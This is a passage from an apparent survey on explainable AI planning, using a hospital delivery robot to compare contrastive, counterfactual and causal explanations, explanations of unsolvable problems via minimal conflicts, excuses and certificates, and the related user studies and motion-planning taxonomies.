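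Some systems explain a plan without comparing it with another. The same paper describes one that helps people assemble a home theatre and answers questions about a step by listing the reasons it is in the plan. The paper calls these questions implicitly contrastive, although the answers don't compare anything.

### Whether "contrastive" is a useful category

If every "why" question has a foil, stated or not, then calling a question contrastive adds nothing to calling it a "why" question. In the study of 15 people, the researchers considered all 157 "why" questions contrastive and set six aside only because they weren't about the plan. A category that excludes so little doesn't help a designer choose what to build. It also makes the categories lopsided, which makes agreement between coders hard to measure.

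The category also conflicts with other schemes. "Why fetch the card?" is attributive by the test of Čyras and colleagues, but contrastive by the user study's coding rule, which puts it in the most common type. Anyone who combined figures from the two schemes would be counting different things under the same name.

The term "contrastive" is more useful for classifying answers than questions. "The robot needs the card to take the corridor" and "Without the card, the delivery would cost 10 instead of 9" can answer the same question, but only the second makes a comparison. The system can read the causal link from the plan, but it has to solve another problem to make the comparison. The seven types of question are informative for a similar reason, since a programmer can tell from each one which constraint to add.

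A classification of questions could still record whether the person stated the foil, the system had to supply it, or the person wanted no comparison. These cases call for different systems, and only the second raises the working group's problem. The published counts can't be re-sorted this way, because the largest type, with 75 questions, combines questions that explicitly asked why the planner hadn't left an action out with questions that only asked why the action was there.

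## Counterfactual and causal explanation

A nurse who asks "Why not take the ramp?" wants to know why the planner rejected the ramp under the existing circumstances. A counterfactual explanation instead states the smallest change to the circumstances that would have changed the decision, such as "If the lift had been in service, the robot would have taken it." To find this change, a program alters the circumstances, lets the planner choose freely, and records its choice.

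The two kinds of answer can use the same fact. Miller quotes Peter Lipton's condition that a contrastive explanation must cite a causal difference between what happened and the alternative. The difference between the corridor and the lift is that the lift is out of service, and the counterfactual explanation changes this same fact. For the ramp, the answers differ. The contrastive answer is that the ramp plan costs 10 and the corridor plan costs 9, while a counterfactual answer is that the robot would have taken the ramp if the corridor had cost 8 instead of 6.

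### What counts as the smallest change

Let $x$ describe the circumstances, $f(x)$ the decision, and $F$ the set of circumstances that the explanation may consider. The task is then

$$\min_{x' \in F} d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the actual and the altered circumstances. Čyras and colleagues describe the same idea in words, as a minimal modification of the input that makes the system return a different output. For a classifier, $x$ is a single input. For a planner it is the whole planning problem, so testing each candidate means planning again.

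A simple distance adds up the changes and gives each a price $w_i$:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - x'_i|.$$

The table lists four changes that would make the hospital robot switch from the corridor to another plan. Costs are whole numbers, changing a cost by one unit has a weight of 1, and the robot stays with the corridor if another plan costs the same.

| Change | New plan and its cost | Facts changed | Distance if the lift's price is 1 | Distance if the lift's price is 5 |
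|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in service | Lift, 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Corridor costs 8, not 6 | Ramp, 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ramp costs 6, not 8 | Ramp, 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor and ramp both cost 7 | Ramp, 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the lift has a price of 1, repairing it is the smallest change. At a price of 5 it is the largest, and the other three tie. If the distance simply counts the facts that change, the first three tie. Nothing in the planning problem determines which distance is right. (With fractional costs, there may be no smallest change at all. The corridor's cost has to rise by more than 1, and there is no smallest number greater than 1, so the program needs a minimum step.)

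The set $F$ of allowed changes matters as much as their weights. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that many researchers want counterfactual explanations to be actionable and feasible, so that people can use them to get a better result. A technician can have the lift repaired, but a nurse can't, and nobody would deliberately make the corridor slower. But a technician could enter an 8 in the table of actions, and the robot would then avoid the corridor because its model was wrong. $F$ therefore also has to specify whether the changes are to the hospital or to the planner's description of it.

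For robots, it may be wrong to require that people be able to act on a counterfactual explanation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reports an argument by Gjærum and colleagues that people can seldom change a robot's circumstances, and that it is enough for the altered state and the resulting action to be physically possible. "If the corridor had cost 8" meets this requirement, since crossing a crowded corridor could well use more charge. The staff can also see from it how close the decision was.

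*From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared explanations of automatic events in smart environments. Participants preferred plain causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation. This suggests that a nurse in a hurry would rather hear "The lift is out of service", while a technician trying to fix the lift would rather hear "If the lift had been working, the robot would have used it."

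### When one decision follows another

In a sequence of actions, an early change affects every later state. Suppose the robot fetches the card, loads the parcel and tries the corridor, but the card reader fails, as it does one time in ten, and the parcel arrives late. If the robot had taken the ramp, it would have been at the ward instead of the depot, and the rest of the recorded actions would no longer make sense. A program therefore has to work out a new history from that point on instead of just replacing one line of the record.

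The program also has to decide how to treat chance. Suppose the staff ask whether the parcel would have arrived on time if the robot had loaded it before fetching the card. The robot would still have reached the door at the same moment and in the same state. If the program samples the card reader's behaviour again, the door opens nine times out of ten, so swapping the two steps seems to solve the problem. If it keeps the original random outcome, the reader fails again and the swap makes no difference, which is surely what the staff would expect.

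Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, hold chance fixed as far as the record allows. They start from an observed sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and treat each next state as the winner of a contest:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\ \{\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + U_{t,s}\}.$$

Each possible next state $s$ gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $U_{t,s}$, and the state with the highest score becomes the next state. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each state is chosen with exactly its own probability. Once the program knows which state was chosen, it keeps only random numbers consistent with that result and recomputes the scores for a different action. At the hospital door, the same state and action at the same step lead to the same next state, so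 the reader fails again.

The method then looks for better actions $a'_t$, with at most $k$ of them different from the observed ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s'_t,a'_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t \mathbf{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \le k.$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $s'_t$ are the states in the altered history. The distance is the number of changed actions, which is capped rather than minimised. The solution is a policy because the record doesn't fully determine the random numbers, so several altered histories may remain possible. The program works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes still available, it compares keeping the observed action with changing it. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, the computation grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$, which is manageable when there are few states.

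Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were the 11 themes a therapist could choose for a weekly session. Changing a few themes would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients, though the average improvement exceeded 3 per cent for a fifth of patients. For one patient whose condition had worsened from about the tenth session, the program suggested replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this suggestion sensible.

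These results depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully check against the records. Many models of chance produce the same probabilities but give different results for what would have happened in a particular case, and Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the model they chose. Their model also includes only a patient's severity and the session's theme. If therapists chose themes for reasons missing from the data, the suggested changes could be wrong.

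The method also shows how different actions would affect the outcome, whereas the lift example at the start of this section is about how different circumstances would affect the decision. A therapist may learn what would have worked better, but not why anyone chose the original themes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran no user study, but *ACTER* (2024) reports one. Participants watched simulated cars crash on a highway and saw either altered sequences of actions that would have avoided the crash or explanations that suggested no action. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified and corrected the failures. This is a reason not to assume that people who see a better sequence understand what went wrong, though it doesn't prove that such sequences are useless.

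### Causes and responsibility

A counterfactual explanation gives one change that would have been enough to alter the outcome. Someone may also want to know how much each of several facts contributed, which requires a definition of a cause. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of background facts that stay fixed (the context), variables that could be causes, and equations that determine how the variables affect one another. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between context and possible causes with a house fire. The fire needs oxygen, but naming oxygen as the cause would not be a useful explanation, so oxygen belongs in the context.

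Their definition follows work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a fact is a weak cause of an event if:

- the fact and the event both occurred;
- changing the fact, perhaps together with some other variables, would have prevented the event;
- changing only those other variables would not have prevented it.

The other variables form the witness set $W$. A weak cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a weak cause. Its responsibility is

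$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+|W|}.$$

Suppose the hospital lift has both a broken motor and a jammed door. Repairing both would make the robot leave the corridor, but repairing only one would not. The broken motor is therefore a cause with one witness, the jammed door, and each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. If the motor were the only fault, its responsibility would be 1.

Nashed and colleagues apply this to Markov decision processes, with a causal model of the planner's calculation and not of the physical world. The event is that the policy chooses one action and not another in a given state. Its causes can be of four types:

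- features of the current state, such as whether the lift is in service;
- rewards, including costs such as the corridor's 6 units;
- probabilities, such as the card reader's one-in-ten chance of failure;
- valuable or harmful future states, such as reaching the ward with the parcel.

Counterfactuals with similar wording can require different calculations. To test a change to a feature of the state, such as "if the lift had worked", the program keeps the policy and looks up what it would do in the changed state. To test a change to a reward or probability, such as "if the corridor had cost 8", the program has to work out the policy again.

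### How MeanRESP scores causes

Exact causal analysis quickly becomes too slow, so Nashed and colleagues developed an algorithm called MeanRESP, which can test a sample of the possibilities. It takes a variable or set of variables and proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses $\beta$ witness variables, starting with none, and gives them new values.
2. It skips any setting in which these new values alone change the decision.
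3. It tries the alternative values of the candidate cause and notes what share of them change the decision.
4. It adds up these shares to get $\sigma$, then divides by the number of settings tried, $t$, and by $1+\beta$.

The score is therefore $\rho = \sigma/\big(t(1+\beta)\big)$. It is higher when a cause needs fewer witnesses and when more alternative values would change the decision.

What counts as "many" depends on which values the program considers. The robot leaves the corridor if the corridor costs 8 or more, or if the ramp costs 6 or less. Neither change needs a witness, so the score is the share of permitted costs that make the robot leave the corridor.

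| Permitted costs | Score of the corridor's cost | Score of the ramp's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 1 to 20 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The ramp's cost is the more important cause in the first row and the less important in the second, although nothing about the hospital has changed. The range of permitted values affects the ranking of causes much as the prices affect which change is smallest. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) includes an example with the same issue, in which a robot crosses a grid towards one of several goals. Rewards could range from −100 to 100, and one goal's reward didn't qualify as a cause because it was already at the maximum.

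In one version of the same example, the robot earned 2 points whenever it repaired itself and lost 1 for each ordinary step. The analysis showed that changing the reward for a particular goal made no difference to the robot's choice, because the robot preferred to go on repairing itself and would never have reached that goal. An engineer who saw this would know that the rewards were badly designed.

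"Causal explanation" isn't a single well-defined category either, because results can depend on which definition of a cause is used. Halpern and Pearl published more than one, and Nashed and colleagues compared scores based on two of them. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 in a driving simulation but only 0.39 in a taxi problem.

### What people preferred

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with simulated highway driving. In the first, 189 people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the new framework, one for each type of cause, and three came from older methods that use rules of thumb. Wherever the two approaches used the same type of information, participants preferred the causal version. Explanations based on the current state or future states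 ranked highest.

The preference may have had little to do with causality. One of the older methods gave the explanation that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision was about 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Anyone would prefer the second, but it also contains more information, and the study didn't control for that. The type of information mattered too. The older explanation based on the current state beat the causal explanations based on rewards and probabilities. (The reported p-values are tiny, but the statistical test assumes independent ratings, and each participant ranked all seven explanations.)

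In the second study, some of the 199 participants were told that they were passengers and the others that they could take control of the car. All of them rated explanations from the new framework for trust, understanding and necessity. The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations about future states. Participants who could take over were also asked when they would do so, and they chose to take over most often after explanations based on rewards and least often after those based on the current state. These choices don't show which explanations were better, because the study didn't establish when taking over would have been the right decision. Both studies measured what participants said they preferred or would do, and neither tested whether participants could predict the car's behaviour.

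*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes CEMA, a system that ranks causes by sampling alternative worlds from a model of how traffic will develop. It doesn't need a causal structure specified in advance. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares CEMA's explanations with ones written by people, a tougher comparison than older algorithms, and reports that participants rated them as highly as good explanations written by other participants.

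### "Contrastive" and "counterfactual" in the literature

The 2026 review by Marfil and colleagues sorts robot explanations by Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is about observing regularities, the middle one about predicting the effects of an action, and the top one about imagining what would have happened otherwise. Of the nine approaches in the review's main table, six are on the middle rung and three on the top. (The review's publication counts stop in January 2024, so it is a limited guide to the latest work.)

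One of the three approaches on the top rung, labelled "Counterfactuals", is the restriction method of Krarup and colleagues, who call their explanations contrastive. The method leaves the circumstances unchanged. In a problem without chance, such as the basic hospital example, nothing random has to be held fixed either, so predicting the effect of an action takes the same calculation as working out what would have happened if the robot had taken it. The two upper rungs then differ only in whether the robot has already acted.

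Miller proposed a clear rule for the two terms. A "counterfactual" is a hypothetical case in which the cause is absent, and a "foil" is the outcome that someone expected instead. Others haven't followed it:

- *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) combines the terms in the phrase "the counterfactual foil (Q)".
- *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes contrastive explanations as those where "we modify the input and observe the reaction" of the model.
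- Marfil and colleagues write that the typical question for a counterfactual explanation is "Why did you do this instead of that?"

The last two usages are almost exactly reversed. The definition of "contrastive" in the second fits what this section has called counterfactual, and the question in the third is the standard contrastive one. Some authors object, and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) states that the terms "are not synonymous". The confusion is understandable because both kinds of explanation refer to something that didn't happen. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes contrastive theories as appealing to a cause or event that did not occur, which covers both of Miller's terms.

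Authors also disagree about how counterfactual and contrastive explanations are related. Saeed and Omlin define them as parallel categories, while Čyras and colleagues treat counterfactuals as one way of giving a contrastive explanation. Comparing what the methods do is more informative than comparing their names.

| Method | What it changes | What it reports | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction method | An action or its timing, as the person suggests | The new plan and its cost | Contrastive |
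| Smallest change | The circumstances | The change that alters the decision | Counterfactual |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | At most $k$ actions | A better outcome | Counterfactual |
| MeanRESP | Features of the state, rewards or probabilities | Causes and their scores | Causal |

The restriction method and the therapy study both change actions and compare the results, so they have more in common with each other than the two "counterfactual" methods do. MeanRESP would fit under all three names because it starts from an action and a foil, tests altered circumstances, and reports causes.

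A taxonomy that lists "contrastive" and "counterfactual" side by side therefore has overlapping categories, and two careful people using different published definitions could classify the same paper differently. Separate scales for what a method changes and what it reports would distinguish all four methods in the table. Old survey counts couldn't be carried over to these scales without rereading each paper to find out what its author meant by the label.

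## Explaining why no plan exists or why goals conflict

Most of the explanations described so far start from something the system decided to do. If the hospital staff tell the robot to deliver the parcel and run the laboratory errand on one charge, no plan does both, so there is no decision to start from. Anyone can check a plan by following its steps, but a report that no plan exists can't be checked that way. The planner may have examined every state it could reach, and a realistic problem has far too many states for a person to review.

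People tend to break a planning problem into subgoals, but Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Couldn't You do that?* that an unsolvable problem has no plan from which to extract them. They called the explanation of missing plans under-studied, and Sarwar (2025) still described it as largely open in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*.

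The robot could give several true answers. The delivery costs at least 9 units and the errand costs 5, while the battery holds 12:

- The delivery and the errand together need 14 units, which is more than the battery holds.
- If the staff give up either job, the robot can do the other.
- If someone repairs the lift, the delivery will cost 5 and the total will be 10.
- A battery that holds 14 units would be enough.

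### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

Let $\Pi(G)$ be the planning problem with the set of goals $G$. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define a minimal conflict as a set of goals $C$ such that

$$\Pi(C) \text{ is unsolvable, but } \Pi(C') \text{ is solvable for every } C' \subsetneq C.$$

A minimal correction is a set of goals $R$ to give up, such that

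$$\Pi(G \setminus R) \text{ is solvable, but } \Pi(G \setminus R') \text{ is unsolvable for every } R' \subsetneq R.$$

When the delivery and the errand are the only goals, they form one conflict with two corrections, giving up the delivery or giving up the errand. The relationship between conflicts and corrections is clearer with a third goal, so suppose the staff also want the robot to finish with 4 units in reserve.

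| Goals | Charge needed | Possible with 12 units? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and errand | 14 | No |
| Delivery and reserve | 13 | No |
| Errand and reserve | 9 | Yes |

The robot can meet any one of the goals alone, so the minimal conflicts are between the delivery and the errand and between the delivery and the reserve. One minimal correction is to give up the delivery, and the other is to give up both the errand and the reserve. The second is minimal even though it gives up two goals, because giving up only one of them would leave a conflict.

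A program can compute the conflicts from the corrections or vice versa. A correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict, since any conflict left whole would still make the problem unsolvable. The minimal corrections are exactly the sets of goals that do this but would fail if any goal were left out of the set. These are known as minimal hitting sets. Conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal sets that contain at least one goal from every correction. Vasileiou and colleagues use the same relationship to choose which beliefs to correct.

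To find a conflict, a program can list every goal or fact that might contribute to it and test these items one at a time. It removes an item and checks whether the problem is still unsolvable. If it is, the item stays out; otherwise, the item goes back in. For the two original jobs, suppose the list contains the delivery, the errand, the 12-unit limit, the broken lift and the rule that the corridor door needs a card. Removing any of the first four makes the problem solvable, so they all go back in. Without the card rule, the total would be 13, which is still over the limit, so the rule stays out. The conflict consists of the remaining four items, and removing any one of them is a minimal correction.

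All the robot's possible answers therefore come from a single conflict. Which one is useful depends on what the listener can change. A nurse, for example, can postpone the errand but probably can't order a new battery.

Larger problems can have a great many conflicts. The main test problem of Fouilhé and colleagues had 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. One possible remedy is to show people only the smallest conflict, but finding it can take a very long time. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, compared an algorithm that guarantees the smallest conflict with an off-the-shelf solver that doesn't. The two conflicts were the same size in about 70 per cent of cases, and the guaranteed search took about 40,000 times as long on average.

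Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) built a prototype at Airbus that assigns teams of workers to tasks whose times are already fixed. When the teams can't cover every task, the user can work through the conflicts one by one, relaxing a constraint in each. The user can also accept all or part of a proposed correction, or give the tasks priorities and let the program leave some out. Finding a conflict took about a second, but the average conflict had 10 constraints, which is a lot for a busy planner to read. Strahl and colleagues had not yet tested which method users prefer.

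### Excuses

Planning researchers call the repair of the lift an excuse. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues developed the idea in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010), largely because of a household robot whose sensors often failed. If its camera missed an object on a table, the planner might find no plan, and they wanted the robot to tell its user why.

An excuse is a change to the starting state that would make the problem solvable. It can add objects, such as a spare key, but it can't remove any, and it can't change a fact that could itself satisfy part of the goal. "If the parcel were already at the ward" is therefore not an excuse. Giving up the errand isn't one either, because Göbelbecker and colleagues think people wouldn't usually accept ignoring a goal as an explanation.

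An excuse is "acceptable" if it contains no unnecessary changes. A "good" excuse is an acceptable one that does not follow from a more basic excuse. In the paper's example, a robot has to enter a locked room, and the key is in another locked room. "If the door were unlocked" is acceptable but not good, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it could get the key. Two excuses that follow from each other both count as good. A "perfect" excuse is a good one with the lowest total weight, so someone must assign a weight to each change.

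For the hospital robot, a working lift and a starting charge of 14 are both good excuses, because the robot can't bring about either one. Which of them is perfect depends on how heavily each change is weighted, as with any counterfactual explanation. An excuse is a counterfactual explanation of why there is no plan, so a taxonomy that lists the two as separate types would count the same thing twice.

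The restriction on goal facts can exclude a sensible suggestion. If the staff load the parcel and hand the robot the card before it sets off, the corridor, the unloading and the errand use 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 units, exactly what the battery holds. This may well be the easiest solution. But the parcel's position is part of the goal, so the definition doesn't allow any change to it, and the program would never suggest loading the parcel by hand.

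Excuses are most useful to people who can change the situation or correct the planner's model. If the table of actions wrongly lists the lift as out of service, the technician can use the excuse to find the faulty entry. Finding an excuse is about as hard as planning if the program can add only a limited number of new objects. Without that limit, some planning languages have no algorithm that can always determine whether an excuse exists.

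### Finding where a plan would fail

Someone who expected a plan to exist may want to know where it would go wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues find this point by removing detail from the problem:

1. The program looks for the least detailed version of the problem that is still unsolvable.
2. It removes a little more detail, so that the problem becomes solvable, and finds subgoals that every solution has to achieve.
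3. It returns to the unsolvable version and finds the first of these subgoals that is out of reach, given the ones before it.

They give the example of a taxi service that can't send one car for a woman and three friends. To collect all four, the taxi must at some point hold three passengers, which a new city regulation makes impossible. The explanation is that a taxi can't hold more than two passengers at a time. For the two hospital jobs, an explanation could leave out the card rule, because the problem is unsolvable even without it, but would have to include the broken lift. This kind of explanation suits end users because it gives them a simpler problem and one specific obstacle.

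The method is for problems with only true-or-false facts. Problems with quantities and durations are harder, according to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, because there are many more ways to simplify them. When a problem became unsolvable only because of a person's question, the paper suggests relaxing only the constraints that the question added. The robot might then explain that the suggested action would take too long and leave no time for a necessary later step.

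Sarwar works on systems with continuously changing quantities and looks for waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through. The explanation is the first waypoint the system can't reach. In an example from Sarwar's thesis, a map of 25 cells gives a chain of eight waypoints, and the first unreachable one shows a control engineer where to start looking for the fault. The program examines only routes up to a certain length. The approach works well for a blocked passage but less well for the hospital's two jobs, because the robot can reach the ward and can also complete the errand, so no single place is out of reach.

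### Certificates that a program can check

The explanations so far depend on the planner being right. A certificate of unsolvability is a proof that a separate program can check, so nobody has to trust the planner. It describes a set of states that contains the starting state, has no action leading out of it, and contains no goal state. If all three conditions hold, the goal is unreachable.

An example for the hospital robot is the set of states in which its charge is at least 2 units short of what it needs to finish both jobs.

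- The starting state is in the set, because the robot has 12 units and needs 14.
- No action leads out of the set. An action that costs 3 units uses 3 units of charge and reduces the remaining need by at most 3, so the shortage never shrinks.
- No goal state is in the set, because a robot that has finished needs no more charge and can't have less than zero.

These checks take a few lines, whereas repeating the planner's search would mean going through every state. For *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), Eriksson, Röger and Helmert modified a planner to produce certificates and wrote an independent program to check them. The extra work for the planner was tolerable, and checking was practical. Their *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018) says that without certificates, people have to trust the planner blindly.

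Real certificates can be very complicated. Chakraborti and colleagues consider them unsuitable for end users but useful to designers and AI assistants. A certificate proves only that the planner's model has no solution, so it can be valid even if the model is out of date and a plan does exist.

### Six questions and a study of 131 people

Fouilhé and colleagues use conflicts and corrections in a tool for people who are still deciding which goals to keep. They collected the tool's six types of question from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company.

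| Situation | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No plan exists | Why is the problem unsolvable? | Conflicts |
| No plan exists | How can I make it solvable? | Corrections |
| The plan omits a goal | Why doesn't the plan achieve this goal? | Conflicts |
| The plan omits a goal | What happens if I insist on it? | Conflicts |
| The plan omits a goal | Is it possible? | Conflicts |
| The plan omits a goal | How can I achieve it? | Corrections |

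Let $T$ be the goals that the current plan achieves and $Q$ the goals the person asks about. For the three conflict questions about an omitted goal, the program computes the minimal sets of the form

$$C \setminus Q, \quad\text{where } C \text{ is a minimal conflict and } C \subseteq T \cup Q.$$

Suppose the robot's plan runs the errand and keeps 4 units in reserve, and a nurse asks why it doesn't deliver the parcel. The formula gives two answers: the delivery conflicts with the errand, and it conflicts with the reserve. If the nurse asks how to get the parcel delivered, the only answer is to give up both the errand and the reserve. A nurse who heard only the first conflict might cancel the errand and find that the delivery was still impossible.

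The three conflict questions have the same formal answer, and only the wording differs. Sorting explanations by question rather than by content would put that answer in three categories instead of one.

The researchers tested the tool on 131 people recruited online, who had to plan an afternoon for a parent and two children. Each activity was worth a set number of points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the feasible combination worth the most points. One group of 65 chose questions from a menu and received answers from templates. The other 66 could type their own questions or choose from suggestions. Language models translated their questions into formal ones and put the answers into words.

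The language-model group averaged 20.8 points out of 27 and the template group 20.5, not a significant difference. However, the language-model group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. Both groups had access to the same conflicts and corrections, so the study compares two ways of presenting the same content. It had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found explanations of goal conflicts more effective than none.

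In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. This is encouraging for the conversational version, though it doesn't establish that asking questions caused the higher scores. The participants were also not experts, and all worked on the same problem.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the typed or selected questions by hand and found that the system translated 91 correctly. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, so newer models may well do better. The researchers didn't measure whether the model's summaries of the formal answers were accurate. This is a serious gap, because correctly identifying a conflict is of little use if the summary leaves out one of the goals.

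### When a separate program guesses the causes

A program can also explain a schedule without computing conflicts, by looking at the finished schedule and reporting whatever seems to be in the way. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, tested this approach on satellite scheduling. Khan works for a company, Serana AI, and proposes using minimal conflicts instead. (Khan calls them certificates, although they aren't the kind that Eriksson and colleagues developed.)

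The test had three radar satellites, ten orders for images and a single ground station, in Svalbard. Seven of the orders were impossible. For each, the separate program checked every opportunity to take the image and reported what was blocking the most promising one. In two of the seven cases, it gave a wrong cause. Lack of storage was enough to block both orders, but the program also listed lack of contact with the ground station. If an operator had paid for another contact, both orders would still have been blocked.

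In three other cases the program gave only part of the cause. Two of the satellites had no contact with the station, and the third had too little storage. The minimal conflict included both obstacles, but the program reported only the missing contact. Khan considers this the more serious kind of error. That is debatable because, by Khan's account, removing either obstacle would make these orders possible. An operator who acted on the partial answer would still get the image, and would at worst miss an easier way to get it.

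The 29 per cent comes from one small example that Khan constructed, using the minimal conflicts as the standard of correctness. No satellite operators took part. The test shows that a plausible cause can be the wrong one, just as someone might blame the card rule for the hospital's problem, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Turning "why not?" into an unsolvable problem

When an operator asks why an order isn't in the schedule, Khan's program adds the order and tries to build a new schedule. If none is possible, the program reports a minimal conflict. If the new schedule is worse, the program reports which orders it would displace and how much value would be lost.

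Lera-Leri and colleagues found a way to answer with a conflict in both cases. Their 2025 method combines three groups of constraints:

$$f(x) \le f^*, \qquad \mathcal{C}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_Q.$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ contains the rules of the original problem and $\mathcal{C}_Q$ contains the person's suggestion. The remaining constraint requires the cost $f(x)$ of the new solution to be no higher than the optimal cost $f^*$. If the suggestion would make the solution worse, the combined problem is unsolvable, and the program can look for a minimal conflict. Applied to the hospital robot, whose best delivery plan costs 9, the method gives these results:

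| Question | Is the combined problem solvable? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why not load the parcel before fetching the card? | Yes | The alternative is equally good |
| Why not take the ramp? | No | A plan with the ramp can't cost 9 or less |
| Why not take the lift? | No | The lift is out of service |

The ramp and the lift fall in the same category under the seven question types from the study by Krarup and colleagues. Their conflicts distinguish them, because only the conflict for the ramp includes the cost limit. The conflict for the lift also gives the reason that the restriction method left out.

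*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suggestions that are possible but worse from those that break the rules. It does this by checking whether the conflict includes the cost limit, which can fail when there are several conflicts. Doing both hospital jobs takes 14 units, which exceeds both the cost limit of 9 and the battery's 12. If the solver returned the conflict with the cost limit, doing both would be wrongly classed as possible but worse. Testing the suggestion without the cost limit first would avoid this mistake.

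The 2026 paper applies the method to degree plans. In one example, a student asks why a programming course isn't in semester 4 of 6. The minimal conflict contains eight rules besides the student's suggestion. A compulsory course runs only in autumn and requires one of two spring-only courses, both of which require the programming course. If the student took the programming course in semester 4, they couldn't take either spring course until semester 6, which would leave no autumn semester for the compulsory course.

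The program links any two such rules that share a variable, to show how the rules fit together. The resulting graph is always connected. If it had two separate parts, each part would be solvable, because removing any rule from a minimal conflict makes the rest solvable. The two parts would share no variables, so their solutions together would solve the whole conflict, which is impossible.

A language model, GPT-4o, then turned the conflicts into text. When it had the links, its explanations of degree plans mentioned 84 per cent of the relevant reasons on average, compared with 64 per cent when it had only a list of rules. The links made little difference for conflicts with fewer than five reasons. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose the model in March 2025, so the gap may be smaller with current models. They counted the reasons in the text but didn't test whether students understood it. According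 to a standard readability formula, a reader would need almost 21 years of formal education to understand the explanations, more than undergraduates usually have.

They prefer reasons to numerical comparisons, but for some questions a numerical comparison is the reason. A nurse who asks about the ramp will learn more from "10 units instead of 9" than from a list of rules about loading, unloading and cost limits.

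The method has a clear advantage when the question rests on a false assumption. The student could have taken the programming course in semester 3 without making the degree plan worse, and the program correctly finds no conflict. When the researchers gave a language model only the plan and the course data and asked why the course wasn't in semester 3, it wrongly answered that this would conflict with the prerequisites of subjects scheduled earlier.

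## Classifications made for robot motion and for several agents

The hospital robot's table of actions treats "load parcel" as a single step with a cost of 1. To carry out that step, the robot has to reach for the parcel without hitting the shelf, and a motion planner works out how. A motion planner looks for a trajectory $\xi$, which gives the robot's position and the angles of its joints at every moment from start to goal. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, write the problem as

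$$\min_{\xi} C[\xi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad H_i[\xi] \le 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

where the cost $C$ might be energy or total movement, and the constraints $H_i$ rule out things like collisions and impossible joint angles.

Space is continuous, so there are infinitely many trajectories. Some planners connect randomly chosen configurations into a tree and keep improving their best path until time runs out. Others start from a guess, such as a straight line, and adjust it in small steps, so they can get stuck on a path that no small adjustment improves even though a better one exists. Both kinds may return a path that isn't the best, or report failure on a problem that has a solution.

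### Two questions and six kinds of explanation

The 2021 taxonomy by Brandão and colleagues covers the questions "Why did you fail?" and "Why trajectory A rather than B?" The second can concern the whole movement, part of it, a single joint or a quantity such as power consumption. The taxonomy has six kinds of explanation. In the examples below, the robot reaches for the parcel from the side, but a technician expected it to reach from the front.

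| Kind | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Cost | Reaching from the side takes less movement |
| Constraint | Reaching from the front would break the speed limit for the arm |
| Algorithm parameter | The planner would have found the front approach with 20 more seconds |
| Robot design | The arm is too short to reach from the front |
| Environment | A trolley is in front of the shelf |
| Clarification | That exact movement would hit the shelf. Did you mean this similar one? |

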